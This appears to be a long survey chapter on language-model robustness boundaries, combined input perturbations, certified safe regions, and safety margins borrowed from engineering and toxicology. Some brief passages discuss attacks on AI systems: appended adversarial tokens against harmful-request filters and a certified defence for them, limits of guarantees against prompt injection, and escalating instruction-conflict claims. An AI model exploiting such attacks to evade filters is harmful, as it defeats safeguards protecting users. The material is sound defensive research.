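*MedDialBench*, the study of simulated patients, does combine its dimensions. It varies five aspects of a patient's behaviour, such as how much the patient discloses, across a cooperative baseline and two more difficult levels. It then tests six pairs of behaviours on 85 cases, with five models from GPT-5.4 to Qwen 3.5 Plus as the doctor. It tests each pair only with both behaviours at their most difficult level, so the results cover only the corners of the tested range and can't show where a boundary runs between them.

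For each pair, the study compares accuracy with what multiplication predicts:

ratio = (accuracy with both × baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with first × accuracy with second)

A ratio below 1 means the two behaviours together do more harm than multiplying their separate effects predicts. The three pairs that included invented symptoms had average ratios of 0.70 to 0.81. The other three, which combined behaviours such as withholding facts and denying problems, had ratios of 0.97 to 1.09. Individual models varied more. When the patient both invented symptoms and withheld facts, the ratio was about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 1.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough, since an accuracy near 50% on 85 cases has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

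One case shows how an interaction can arise. The patient has brief attacks of vertigo when changing head position. All five models diagnosed this correctly when the patient only exaggerated how long an attack lasted, and when the patient was only slow to reveal details. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. Further questions had brought out the true duration when the patient only exaggerated, but a patient who was also withholding facts never corrected the false one.

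These strong interactions are little help in locating the boundary. With a cutoff at 80% of baseline, all five models fail when the patient only invents symptoms, so every pair that includes this behaviour is outside the box. Finding the boundary would require testing pairs with milder contradictions, which the study left out because moderate behaviours had little effect on their own.

A model can also cross the boundary without any notable interaction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a baseline of 77.6%, which puts the cutoff at 62.1%. It scored 68.2% when the patient withheld facts, 69.4% when the patient denied problems, and 60.0% when the patient did both. If the two losses simply multiplied, the score would be 61.0%, which is already below the cutoff. The model was only two cases short of passing, though, so its failure could be due to chance.

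### Typing errors in a second language

A fuller grid comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They rewrote test questions in the simple English of beginners with eight different first languages, and added typing errors at three rates to both the original and the rewritten questions. These are some of GPT-5.2's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (accuracy in %):

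| English typical of | No typing errors | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.7 | Critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 | >0.7 |
| French speakers | 73.7 | 73.1 | 70.9 | 68.3 | 0.7 |
| German speakers | 70.6 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 0.4 |
| Arabic speakers | 68.8 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 0.1 |

The last column applies a cutoff of 80% of baseline, or 68.6%. All three kinds of non-native English pass on their own, and so do typing errors at every rate. But the combination fails once typing errors reach a critical rate, which falls as the rewriting becomes more harmful. Some of these critical rates depend on differences of a few tenths of a point, so their exact values are uncertain.

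Multiplication predicts the scores well. At the highest error rate, it gives 69.5%, 66.6% and 64.9% for the three languages, all within about a point of the measured values. For French speakers, though, that difference is enough to change whether the score passes. Where accuracy changes slowly, a small error in predicted accuracy can misplace the boundary.

The same two perturbations interacted differently on other tasks. On GSM8K, the combined loss was on average almost exactly the sum of the separate losses. GPT-5.2's combined loss was larger than the sum on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations, and smaller on IFEval, a test of following instructions. An interaction measured on one task may not hold on another, even for the same model.

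One apparent interaction may be an error in the data. Liu and colleagues report that the combined loss for LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU was 11 points less than the sum of the separate losses. That figure depends heavily on the model's clean score of 69.2%, which is identical to Qwen2.5-7B's. The lightest typing errors lowered the clean score by 10.5 points, but when added to non-native English, they lowered scores by only about one point. If the clean score is too high, much of the interaction disappears.

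### More harm, less harm and no harm

Large interactions between prompt changes don't always matter for the boundary. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five older OpenAI models on 164 programming problems in all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. The largest interaction was in GPT-4o mini, which scored 73.2% when asked for JSON with an expert persona and moderate urgency. That was 12.2 points below the score predicted by adding the separate effects, but the model's baseline was 73.8%, so the combination barely changed its accuracy. The prediction was high because the separate changes had mostly improved the score, and adding their effects counts a problem twice when two changes both fix it.

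A combination can even do less harm than one of its parts alone. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenged models' answers to medical exam questions with misleading follow-up messages. In one comparison, they assumed that a model would get a question wrong under a combination of messages if any of those messages alone made it answer wrongly. The models did better than this in 85% of combinations. Most sequences of three messages did less harm than the most harmful of the three alone. One possible reason is that each new message also gives the model another chance to check its answer.

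In other experiments, combined changes did more damage than their separate effects would predict. *AutoEvoEval* (2025) applied pairs of edits to test questions, and the total loss was often greater than the sum of the separate losses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found success rates of 69.6% to 99.2% under single changes but only 9.2% to 12.9% under some combinations of two or three. If the changes acted independently, even three at the lowest single rate would give a success rate of about 34%, so they seem to interact strongly. Robot control differs greatly from word problems, though, and no rule fits all of these results.

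### Problems that fail inside the boundary

Average accuracy can stay above the cutoff everywhere while individual problems fail in scattered places. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions about photographs. It altered the image in five ways and the question in five ways, each at four strengths, and tested all 400 combinations for every question.

For two small Qwen models, the next analysis included only questions that the model answered correctly in clean form and under each of the 40 changes separately. Between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes. An average over all the combined tests would hide this, because fewer than 0.6% of those tests failed. Repeating the failed tests reproduced about 90% of the failures, so randomness explains few of them.

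Testing only the strongest changes would miss some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, 11% to 14% failed at a weaker combination. In one case, slight blur together with a few confused characters in the question changed the answer from "black" to "brown". Part of the reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger version may have errors in different words from a weaker one.

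Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves ten problems under each change alone but fails them when the changes are combined, and it fails another ten under one of the changes alone but solves them under the combination. The two effects cancel out in the average. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), another study of robots, counts the two groups separately for this reason.

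### The cost of testing combinations

Seven types with six levels each, including zero, make 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations. With 100 problems per combination, that is about 28 million answers for each model. Cheaper designs leave out most combinations, and each can miss something:

| Design | Combinations | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each type alone | 36 | All effects of combining types |
| Pairwise coverage | At least 36 | Failures that need three or more particular levels |
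| Surface fitted to all singles and pairs | 561 | Effects of three or more types, and small pockets of failure |
| Adaptive search along 127 mixtures | At most 381 | Other mixtures, and dips before the crossing |
| Full grid | 279,936 | Failures between the tested levels |

Pairwise coverage means choosing tests so that every level of each type appears at least once with every level of every other type. One test can cover many pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which 9 of 34 valid tests cover every pair. These tests can show that a model sometimes fails when a given pair of levels is present, but because other types are present too, it may not be clear which types caused the failure.

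The guarantee of pairwise testing also depends on what counts as a factor. Wan and Wang treated the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength as four factors, so 25 tests could cover every pair of values. But a failure under slight blur and moderate character confusion depends on all four factors, so pairwise tests can miss it. Their 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models. Testing the strongest combinations first found 65% to 68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The learned order requires complete results from those other models and may miss weaknesses they don't share.

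Researchers can test a few hundred combinations and fit a surface that predicts the results for the rest. The surface can be a formula with a term for each type, its square and each pair of types, which has 36 coefficients for seven types. The pair terms serve the same purpose as k in the formula above. Arif and colleagues instead trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on tests with one or two changes and used it to predict the results with three or four. On four image tasks and one language task, this required 60% to 80% fewer model runs and predicted average accuracy with an error below 7%. An average can be accurate even if the predictions are several points too high for some combinations and too low for others, so researchers should still test some of the predicted combinations near the cutoff.

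Arif and colleagues also propose a first step that takes less work, a statistical test of whether pairs of changes follow the multiplication rule. If every pair among three changes follows it, they think all three together probably do too. This is reasonable, but a model could pass every pair and fail only when all three changes are present.

Adaptive search puts the tests near the boundary. A researcher can pick a mixture, such as stray sentences and misspellings, and increase both together until accuracy falls below the cutoff. Seven types have 127 possible mixtures if all the types in a mixture increase at the same pace, and a binary search finds the crossing in each with at most three tests. This assumes that accuracy only falls as the levels rise. Wan and Wang's results show that accuracy on single questions often doesn't follow this pattern, though average accuracy usually comes closer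 to it.

All of these counts assume that the order of the changes doesn't matter. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions in both orders and found that the loss for Qwen3-8B, which reached about 45% for some pairs, could differ substantially between the two orders. For example, if stray sentences are added before typing errors, some of the errors fall in the irrelevant text, where they do less harm. Treating every order as a separate test would raise the total for seven types from 279,936 to about 481 million. It is far more practical to fix one order, ideally the order in which the changes occur in real use, and report it with the boundary.

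### How rescaling changes the picture

Distances to the boundary depend on the units. If the invented model follows the straight trade-off and receives a problem with 4 stray sentences and 4% misspellings, it reaches the boundary after 4 more sentences or 8 more percentage points of misspellings. The boundary therefore looks closer in the direction of stray sentences. If the researcher counts misspellings per 20 words instead, the second distance becomes 1.6, and the boundary looks closer in the direction of misspellings. Dividing each intensity by its critical value makes both distances 0.4, whichever units the researcher uses.

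Changing units in this way also changes the area of the safe region, but not its share of the box, because the box stretches by the same factor. An uneven scale changes the share too. Suppose the original problem has 100 characters and each stray sentence has 50. Five stray sentences then give a surface-change score of 0.56 and ten give 0.71, so the first five take up most of the axis. Under the straight trade-off, the safe region covers half of the box when the axis shows the number of sentences and 70% when it shows the score, although the same problems pass in both cases.

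The scale also affects which problems the straight trade-off allows. With 10% misspellings, half of the tolerance is left. That leaves room for 5 stray sentences if the axis counts sentences, but only about 2 if it shows the surface-change score. A researcher who uses this rule therefore has to choose a scale and test whether the trade-off is straight on it. The box and multiplication rules give the same answer on either scale because they depend only on the accuracy measured under each type alone.

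## Can a safe region around an input be guaranteed?

A robustness boundary describes average accuracy over many problems. Someone who needs the answer to one problem wants to know how much its wording can change before the answer changes. If no change up to some size causes a failure, the texts within that distance form a safe region around the input. Researchers can look for such a region by testing variants of the text, or try to prove that no variant inside it fails.

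### The nearest failure

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, define two distances for a single input. The minimal distance to failure is the distance from the original text, t, to the nearest variant, x, on which the model fails:

minimal distance to failure = min{distance(x, t) : the model fails on x}

A variant is safe if the model passes it and every variant closer to the original. The maximal safe distance is the distance from the original to the farthest safe variant.

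In a continuous space, such as images with finely adjustable brightness, the two distances are equal. Texts have gaps between them, so the distances can differ. Suppose that Claire's problem has only four variants:

| Distance from the original | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The maximal safe distance is 2 and the minimal distance to failure is 4, because no variant exists at distance 3. The variant at distance 5 passes but doesn't count as safe, since a nearer one fails. If a second variant existed at distance 4 and passed, the maximal safe distance would also be 4, even though the other variant at that distance fails. Only variants nearer than the minimal distance to failure are certain to pass.

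### Searching for the tipping point

Paul and colleagues measured these distances for models that write Java programs from short descriptions. Their search has five steps:

1. Generate variants of the description by replacing up to five words. The substitutes come from each word's five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors that places words with similar uses close together.
2. Measure how far each variant is from the original and sort the variants, nearest first.
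3. Have the model write a program for the original and then for each variant in turn, and run the programs on automatically generated tests.
4. Stop at the first variant whose program behaves differently from the original's. This variant is the first failure, and the one just before it is the last success.
5. If no variant fails, generate more and continue.

They call the last success and first failure a tipping point. They tested four models on 900 tasks, and all four are now several generations old. These are the average distances between the vectors representing the original and altered descriptions:

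| Model | Last success | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.531 |
| Codex | 0.481 | 0.510 |
| Falcon | 0.378 | 0.407 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.375 | 0.402 |

The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paired tests found no significant difference between Codex and Llama 2, even though the margins of error are at most 0.02. Tasks with more complex solutions reached their tipping points sooner, as did tasks on advanced topics such as multithreading.

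Paul and colleagues sorted the variants of each task by the number of replaced words. The first variant that led the model to write an incorrect program had an average of 1.42 replaced words for Codex and 1.09 for Llama 2. Every variant has at least one replaced word, so a single word must have been enough in at least 58% of the tasks for Codex and 91% for Llama 2. The researchers conclude that a model typically starts to fail when two or three words change, but that figure averages over ten ways of measuring distance and makes the models look more robust than they were.

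Some of these failures may be reasonable responses to a changed request. In one published variant, the "character" that a program should replace becomes a "protagonist". Paul and colleagues allow such variants because users also choose wrong words, but writing a different program is an understandable response to that change. The comparison also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that wrote the same wrong program for every variant would be rated perfectly robust.

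### What a search can miss

Paul and colleagues prove that their search finds the true minimal distance to failure if it includes every variant up to the distance of the first failure. If it leaves some out, an untested variant may fail at a smaller distance, so the distance found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and the safe distance derived from it may be too large.

Testing every variant quickly becomes impractical. One of their tasks is "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character", which has 12 words. If each word has five substitutes and each test takes 350 seconds, roughly the time they report, a complete search on one computer would take:

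| Words replaced | Variants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 hours |
| Up to 2 | 1,710 | 7 days |
| Up to 3 | 29,210 | 4 months |
| Up to 4 | 338,585 | 4 years |
| Up to 5 | 2,813,585 | 31 years |

The study generated an average of 236 variants per task, so it must have left out most of the possible combinations. Paul and colleagues estimate their error at below 5%, because the distances of the last success and first failure differ by about that much on average. But this gap only measures how close those two tested variants were in distance. If a variant at distance 4.0 passes and one at 4.1 fails, the gap is about 2.5%, but an untested variant at distance 1 might also fail.

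Testing all 60 one-word replacements is feasible and would give a guarantee, provided the model always gives the same output for the same text. The guarantee would cover only that description and those substitutes. Larger regions need a proof that doesn't depend on testing every variant.

### Randomised smoothing

The best-known guarantee of this kind comes from image classification. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved it for a method called randomised smoothing. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than this radius can alter the result:

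radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that, for any classifier, the winning label can lose only a limited share of the vote.

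The radius is measured the same way as the length of a noise vector. In an image made of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.16 allows someone to change every number by about 0.003, or a single number from 0 to 1. The label is guaranteed to stay the same, but it may already be wrong. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the classifier when it sees a single image.

Researchers have to estimate p_A from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, 100 copies support a radius of only 0.75 at 99.9% confidence when σ is 0.5. The radius rises to 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.60 with 10,000.

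Researchers could add noise to a language model's token vectors and calculate a radius in the same way. The certificate would be valid, but it might not cover any other text. Suppose the vectors of different tokens are always at least 1.5 apart. Changing one token then moves the input by at least 1.5, which is outside a radius of 1.16, and changing ten moves it by at least 4.7 (1.5 × √10). A paraphrase can also add or remove tokens, and the formula doesn't define a distance between inputs with different numbers of vectors.

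### Certificates for changed words

Other certificates deal with words directly. In 2019, Jia and colleagues gave each word a list of allowed substitutes and calculated the range that every number inside a small classifier could take across all combinations of substitutes. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final range, no combination can change the prediction. On film reviews, their specially trained models kept 75% accuracy against the most harmful substitutions the researchers found, compared with 8% for a normally trained model.

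Smoothing can also work by hiding words. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with most of its words masked at random, and the most common label wins. If someone changes d words, only the copies that show at least one of those words are affected. For a text of L words with k left visible, their share is

1 − C(L − d, k)/C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 50 words and five visible, changing two words affects 19% of the copies and changing three affects 28%. If a label wins 75% of the copies, it is certain to keep at least 56% after any two words change, so it still wins. After three changes it is certain of only 47%, and the certificate no longer holds. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2021 that a method of this type certified more than half of the texts in a set of news stories against any change of five words.

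This approach suits identifying topics and sentiment, which a few visible words can reveal, but it is a poor fit for reasoning. With 90% of its 17 words hidden, Claire's problem would show only one or two words, and no model could solve it. The certificate also covers every possible replacement, including those that should change the answer. If "five-egg" replaced "three-egg", for example, it would guarantee a wrong answer. A useful certificate for reasoning would cover only changes that preserve the meaning, but there is no formula for that set. Lists of substitute words approximate it but leave out paraphrases that reorder or add words.

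Certificates can cover added text when the task is simple enough. Kumar and colleagues proposed one in 2023 for filters that detect harmful requests. Their method removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a set limit, and runs the filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has added no more tokens to the end than the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the method is certain to catch the attack if the filter would have caught the request alone. This guarantee does not extend to a chain of thought.

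### Bounds on a chain of thought

A theorem in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, does apply to reasoning in steps. It represents the question as a vector x and the state of the reasoning after step k as a vector h_k. Each step combines the previous state with the question:

h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x)

The theorem assumes a limit on how much one step can amplify a difference, known as Lipschitz continuity:

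‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The constant γ limits how much of an earlier difference carries over to the next step, and C limits how much a difference in the question adds at each step. Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1, so earlier differences fade. If the question changes by δ, the state after K steps then changes by at most

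(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) × ‖δ‖

where A is the largest possible change after the first step, as a multiple of the change in the question. Suppose that the answer stays the same as long as the final state moves by no more than R. Dividing R by the multiplier in brackets gives the change in the question that the model is certain to tolerate. With unlimited steps, this approaches R(1 − γ)/C.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a perturbation. Their theorem does not support this. The multiplier falls with more steps only if A is greater than C/(1 − γ). But the first step starts from the same state for both versions of the question, so by the assumption above, A can't exceed C. This is the multiplier for γ = 0.5 and C = 1:

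| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, the largest value allowed | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| A = 4, not possible here | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2 |

The multiplier rises in the first row because the model rereads the altered question at every step, which adds a new difference before the old one has faded. The largest change the model is guaranteed to tolerate therefore shrinks as the chain gets longer.

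The bound describes only the worst case, so longer chains may still help in practice. The theorem can't establish the paper's other main conclusion, that some effect always remains after unlimited steps, because a model completely unaffected by the perturbation would also satisfy the bound.

The theorem applies to linear self-attention, a simplified version of the layers in which a language model combines information from different tokens. The tolerated change gets smaller as the vectors for the question and the reasoning state get longer. An appendix derives a similar bound for a single standard attention layer. Neither result covers a full language model, which has many layers and writes tokens between steps, where a small disturbance can leave the chosen token unchanged.

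Wang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Llama 2 to Qwen3, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with 11 to 29 different prompts and scored how much the answers varied, from 0 if all were the same to 1 if all were different. If 12 of 16 prompts gave one answer and the other four all gave a second answer, the score would be 0.20. On mathematics, the average score was 0.475 for Llama 2 and 0.097 for Qwen3. Answers varied more when the prompts differed more, with a correlation of 0.62.

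Answers also generally varied less when the chain of thought had more steps. When the researchers asked for between 1 and 16 steps, the variation fell and then levelled off. This is the best evidence for their view that longer reasoning helps, but it comes from the measurements, not the theorem. The comparison is also partly between different models and questions, because the models did not always write the number of steps requested.

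None of these experiments certifies a safe region for a real model. Wang and colleagues estimated γ by treating the upper bound as an exact equation, which gave values between 0.014 and 0.896. A certificate would need a value that holds for every possible pair of questions and states, which a fit to a sample can't provide.

### Robustness scores and bad outputs

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proposes scores that average safe regions over many inputs. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the score R_class is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same under every perturbation up to a chosen size. If the model never gives a bad output on clean inputs, and attacks never exceed that size, then

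probability of a bad output under attack ≤ 1 − R_class

If 90% of inputs have a safe region of the chosen size, attacks can succeed at most 10% of the time. If the model also gives bad outputs on 5% of clean inputs, the limit rises to 15%. The proof holds for any model that always gives the same answer to the same text. It doesn't cover prompt injections that add more text than the chosen size allows. For those, Maloyan suggests fitting a curve to measured attacks, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

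R_class is difficult to measure because doing so requires checking every perturbation of each input. Running a set of attacks and counting the inputs that survive overestimates R_class if the attacks miss some failures. Using that estimate in the formula would make the guarantee too strong, so the bound has the same problem as the search for a tipping point.

For longer answers, Maloyan proposes a second score, R_stab. It compares a model's next-token probabilities under the original and perturbed prompts, keeping the answer so far the same. The difference at each token ranges from 0 to 1, and the score is 1 minus the largest average difference that any allowed perturbation causes. Averaging can hide a decisive error. If a perturbation completely changes one token in a 100-token solution, from "7" to "6", and leaves the others alone, the score for that input is still 0.99. Maloyan notes that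 nobody has used this score to prove a limit on bad outputs.

### Guarantees for systems with several parts

A product may combine a model with a search tool or with other models. Maloyan derives results for four such arrangements:

| System | What follows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A retriever, which finds documents, and a model | The output changes by at most K_d × K_r + K_q times the change in the query | Known limits on how much the retriever amplifies a change in the query (K_r), and the model a change in the documents (K_d) or the query (K_q) |
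| A chain of d agents | The chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)^d | Each agent fails with probability V, independently, and none corrects another's mistake |
| A committee that takes a majority vote | The verdict stays the same throughout the region | More than half of the members give the same verdict throughout the region |
| Two components in sequence | The final answer stays the same throughout the region | The first component's output stays the same throughout the region, and the second always treats identical inputs alike |

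In the retriever result, if K_r is 2, K_d is 0.5 and K_q is 1, the output can change by at most twice as much as the query. In practice, researchers can only estimate these constants from examples. As Maloyan points out, the largest amplification in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and may be well below it, so the estimate can't guarantee a safe region.

The result for chains applies the formula for compounding errors to agents instead of steps. If agents can correct earlier mistakes, the formula gives an upper limit on the chain's failure rate, but it still requires the agents' errors to be independent. Agents built on the same model may well share weaknesses, so their errors may not be independent.

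The committee result doesn't require the models' errors to be independent. If three of five models all give the same verdict throughout the region, the other two can't change the outcome. But a safe region still has to be established for each of the three, and their shared verdict may be wrong.

The last result is the easiest to use with a large language model, because the first component can be an ordinary program whose behaviour is easy to check. For example, a program could convert all letters to lower case and reduce every run of spaces to one before the text reaches the model. Versions of a problem that differ only in capitals and repeated spaces would then become the same text, so a model of any size would give them the same answer, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same text. Hosted models don't always do this, even at temperature zero. The program must also not erase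 anything that matters. If "US sales" becomes "us sales", for instance, "us" could be read as either the country or the pronoun.

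## How could a boundary become a margin of safety?

A robustness boundary marks where a model begins to fail too often, so a sensible operator keeps well inside it. The margin of safety is how far a system's operating conditions stay inside the boundary, expressed as a distance, ratio or probability. Operating conditions are the perturbations the deployed system meets and how often it meets them. Structural engineers and toxicologists have long set safety margins, but they rely on measurements that researchers rarely have for language models.

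### Loads and doses

Engineers express a safety margin as a ratio of capacity to load. For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a factor of safety of 1.5 on the limit load, the highest load expected in service. A part that will carry at most 100 tonnes must therefore be able to carry 150. The current rule for rotorcraft in the eCFR, the code's online edition, uses the same factor.

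A fixed factor makes sense only if engineers know the load. The aircraft rules require them to check their load calculations against flight measurements unless they can show that the calculation method is reliable. Another rule in the eCFR requires a special factor for some parts, including those that have an uncertain critical design value, are likely to deteriorate before replacement, or vary in manufacture.

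Toxicologists can't test people to the point of harm, so they usually start from animals. In the method set out in EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, they first choose a level of response, such as a 10% extra risk of some harm. They fit a curve to the results and find the dose that produces this response, called the benchmark dose. To allow for error in the experiment, they take the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval around that dose. They then divide by uncertainty factors:

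acceptable dose = lower limit on benchmark dose / (factor 1 × factor 2 × …)

Suppose the benchmark dose is 30 mg per kilogram of body weight per day and its lower limit is 20 mg. Dividing the lower limit by 10 for the difference between animals and people, and by another 10 for differences among people, gives 0.2 mg.

These factors of 10 are conventions used when knowledge is missing. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, describes factors of 10 and 3 (roughly the square root of 10) as common defaults when there are no data on the specific compound. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) explains that the animal-to-human factor covers both how the body takes up a chemical and how the tissues react to it. If researchers can calculate the first part, they need a factor of only 3 for the second, so better knowledge allows a smaller margin.

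The benchmark dose improves on an older starting point, the highest dose at which a study detected no harm. Under the older method, smaller studies tended to produce higher "safe" doses because they could miss more harm. If none of 10 animals is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 31%, compared with 7% if none of 50 is harmed. EPA cites analyses in which the response at these "safe" doses averaged about 5% to 20% above the background level.

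Researchers who test language models could easily repeat this mistake. If they define a threshold as the first intensity with a statistically significant loss of accuracy, testing fewer problems will tend to raise it. Using a lower confidence limit has the opposite effect, because a smaller test gives a wider interval and so a lower limit. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommends the lower limit. It also uses the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one to show how uncertain the estimate is, and this ratio would be just as informative for a critical intensity.

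### What both fields need

Both methods depend on four things, and language models have a rough counterpart for each:

| | Aircraft structure | Chemical | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Force | Dose | Sentences, share of words, tiers |
| Capacity | Load that the structure can carry | Lower limit on the benchmark dose | Lower limit on the critical intensity |
| Load | Highest load expected in service | People's actual exposure | Perturbations in real inputs |
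| Tolerable failure | Implicit in the prescribed factor | Chosen response level, then uncertainty factors | Cutoff, or a permitted failure rate |

The first problem is that dividing a boundary by a safety factor requires a scale of amounts. This works for forces and doses, since half a dose is a definite amount. But Golsefid's tiers of conflicting instructions only have an order, so two-thirds of a claim to be an administrator has no meaning.

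A factor of safety for language models has to be stated with its scale, because the same factor can give different limits even on two numerical scales. Suppose a model's critical intensity is 10 stray sentences of 50 characters each, added to a problem of 100 characters. Dividing the number of sentences by a factor of safety of 1.5 gives a limit of 6.7 sentences. On the surface-change score, the same threshold is 0.71, and dividing that by 1.5 gives 0.48, or only 3.6 sentences.

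The factor also has no established size. Applying toxicology's two factors of 10 would reduce those 10 sentences to a tenth of a sentence, which would rule out nearly every real message. A factor of 1.5 might be too small. To choose a factor from evidence, researchers would need many cases in which they measured a threshold on a benchmark and then in real use, and they have no such record.

### Why a ratio is not enough

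Suppose that capacity and load are both normally distributed. Capacity has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and load has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of s. For a language model, capacity could be the number of stray sentences at which it fails on a particular problem, and load could be the number of those sentences in the message.

The system fails when the load exceeds the capacity. If the two are independent, the spare capacity (capacity minus load) also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 10 − 4 = 6 and a standard deviation of √(2² + s²). The probability of failure is the chance that spare capacity is below zero:

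P(failure) = Φ(−6/√(4 + s²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The ratio of the means is 2.5 in every row of this table:

| Standard deviation of load | Probability of failure | Load exceeded 5% of the time | Mean capacity divided by that load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

Failure is about 13 times as likely in the last row as in the first. To bring it down to 0.4%, the mean capacity would have to rise from 10 to 13.7, which would make the ratio 3.4. Comparing capacity with a high load instead of the average load reveals much of the difference, which is a good reason for the aircraft rules to start from the highest expected load.

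The assumption that load and capacity are independent is also doubtful for language models. A customer with a complicated case probably writes a longer and messier message, and Yang and colleagues found that distractors do more harm on problems with more steps. High loads would then tend to coincide with low capacities. If the correlation between the two is −0.5, the failure rate in the last row rises from 4.8% to 8.4%.

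The normal distribution is only a convenience here. In the last row, it gives about a 9% chance of a negative load, which is impossible for a count of sentences. Measured frequencies should replace it when real data are available.

### Failure under operating conditions

The calculation above assumes each problem has a sharp threshold. Many models instead become gradually less reliable as intensity rises, so they sometimes fail well inside the boundary. Their expected failure rate requires a different calculation.

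Suppose a system receives N requests. If a share f(x) of them has intensity x, and the model fails on a share r(x) of those, then N × f(x) × r(x) requests fail at that intensity. Adding up all the intensities and dividing by N gives

expected failure rate = Σ f(x) × r(x)

If there are several types of perturbation, x stands for a combination of intensities. In this example, one model operates under two sets of conditions, with 10,000 requests in each:

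| Level | Failure rate | Conditions 1: share of requests | Conditions 1: failures | Conditions 2: share of requests | Conditions 2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 80 | 80% | 80 |
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 30 | 10% | 20 |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 20 | 4% | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 3% | 60 |
| 5 | 60% | 0% | 0 | 3% | 180 |
| **Total** | | | **150 (1.5%)** | | **360 (3.6%)** |

The model and its critical level are the same under both sets of conditions, and the average level is similar (1.26 and 1.39). Yet failures are more than twice as common under the second set, and half of those failures come from the 3% of requests at level 5. An organisation that tolerates failure in 2% of requests has half a percentage point to spare under the first set but exceeds its limit under the second.

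An acceptable total, such as the 3.6% here, can also hide a level where the model does more harm than good. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the 120 correct answers at level 5 do 120 units of good and the 180 wrong ones do 720 units of harm, so someone else should handle requests at that level.

Measuring the sum well requires a different allocation of tests from finding a threshold. Suppose the failure rates above come from 100 tests at each level. Replacing each rate with the upper end of its one-sided 95% interval raises the sum under the first set of conditions from 1.5% to 5.0%. Most of the increase comes from level 1, which receives 80% of requests and where one failure in 100 tests is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.4%. With 2,000 tests at level 1 and the same measured rates, the sum falls to 2.7%. Both upper estimates are more cautious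 than necessary, since the measured rates are unlikely to all be underestimates. Still, a researcher who runs nearly all the tests around the cutoff will have a poor estimate of the failure rate, even with a good estimate of the threshold.

### Where a system is meant to work

Designers of self-driving vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to drive itself. It might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow. The designers choose this domain but have to measure the robustness boundary. The domain should lie well inside the boundary, and the system needs a way to detect when it has left the domain.

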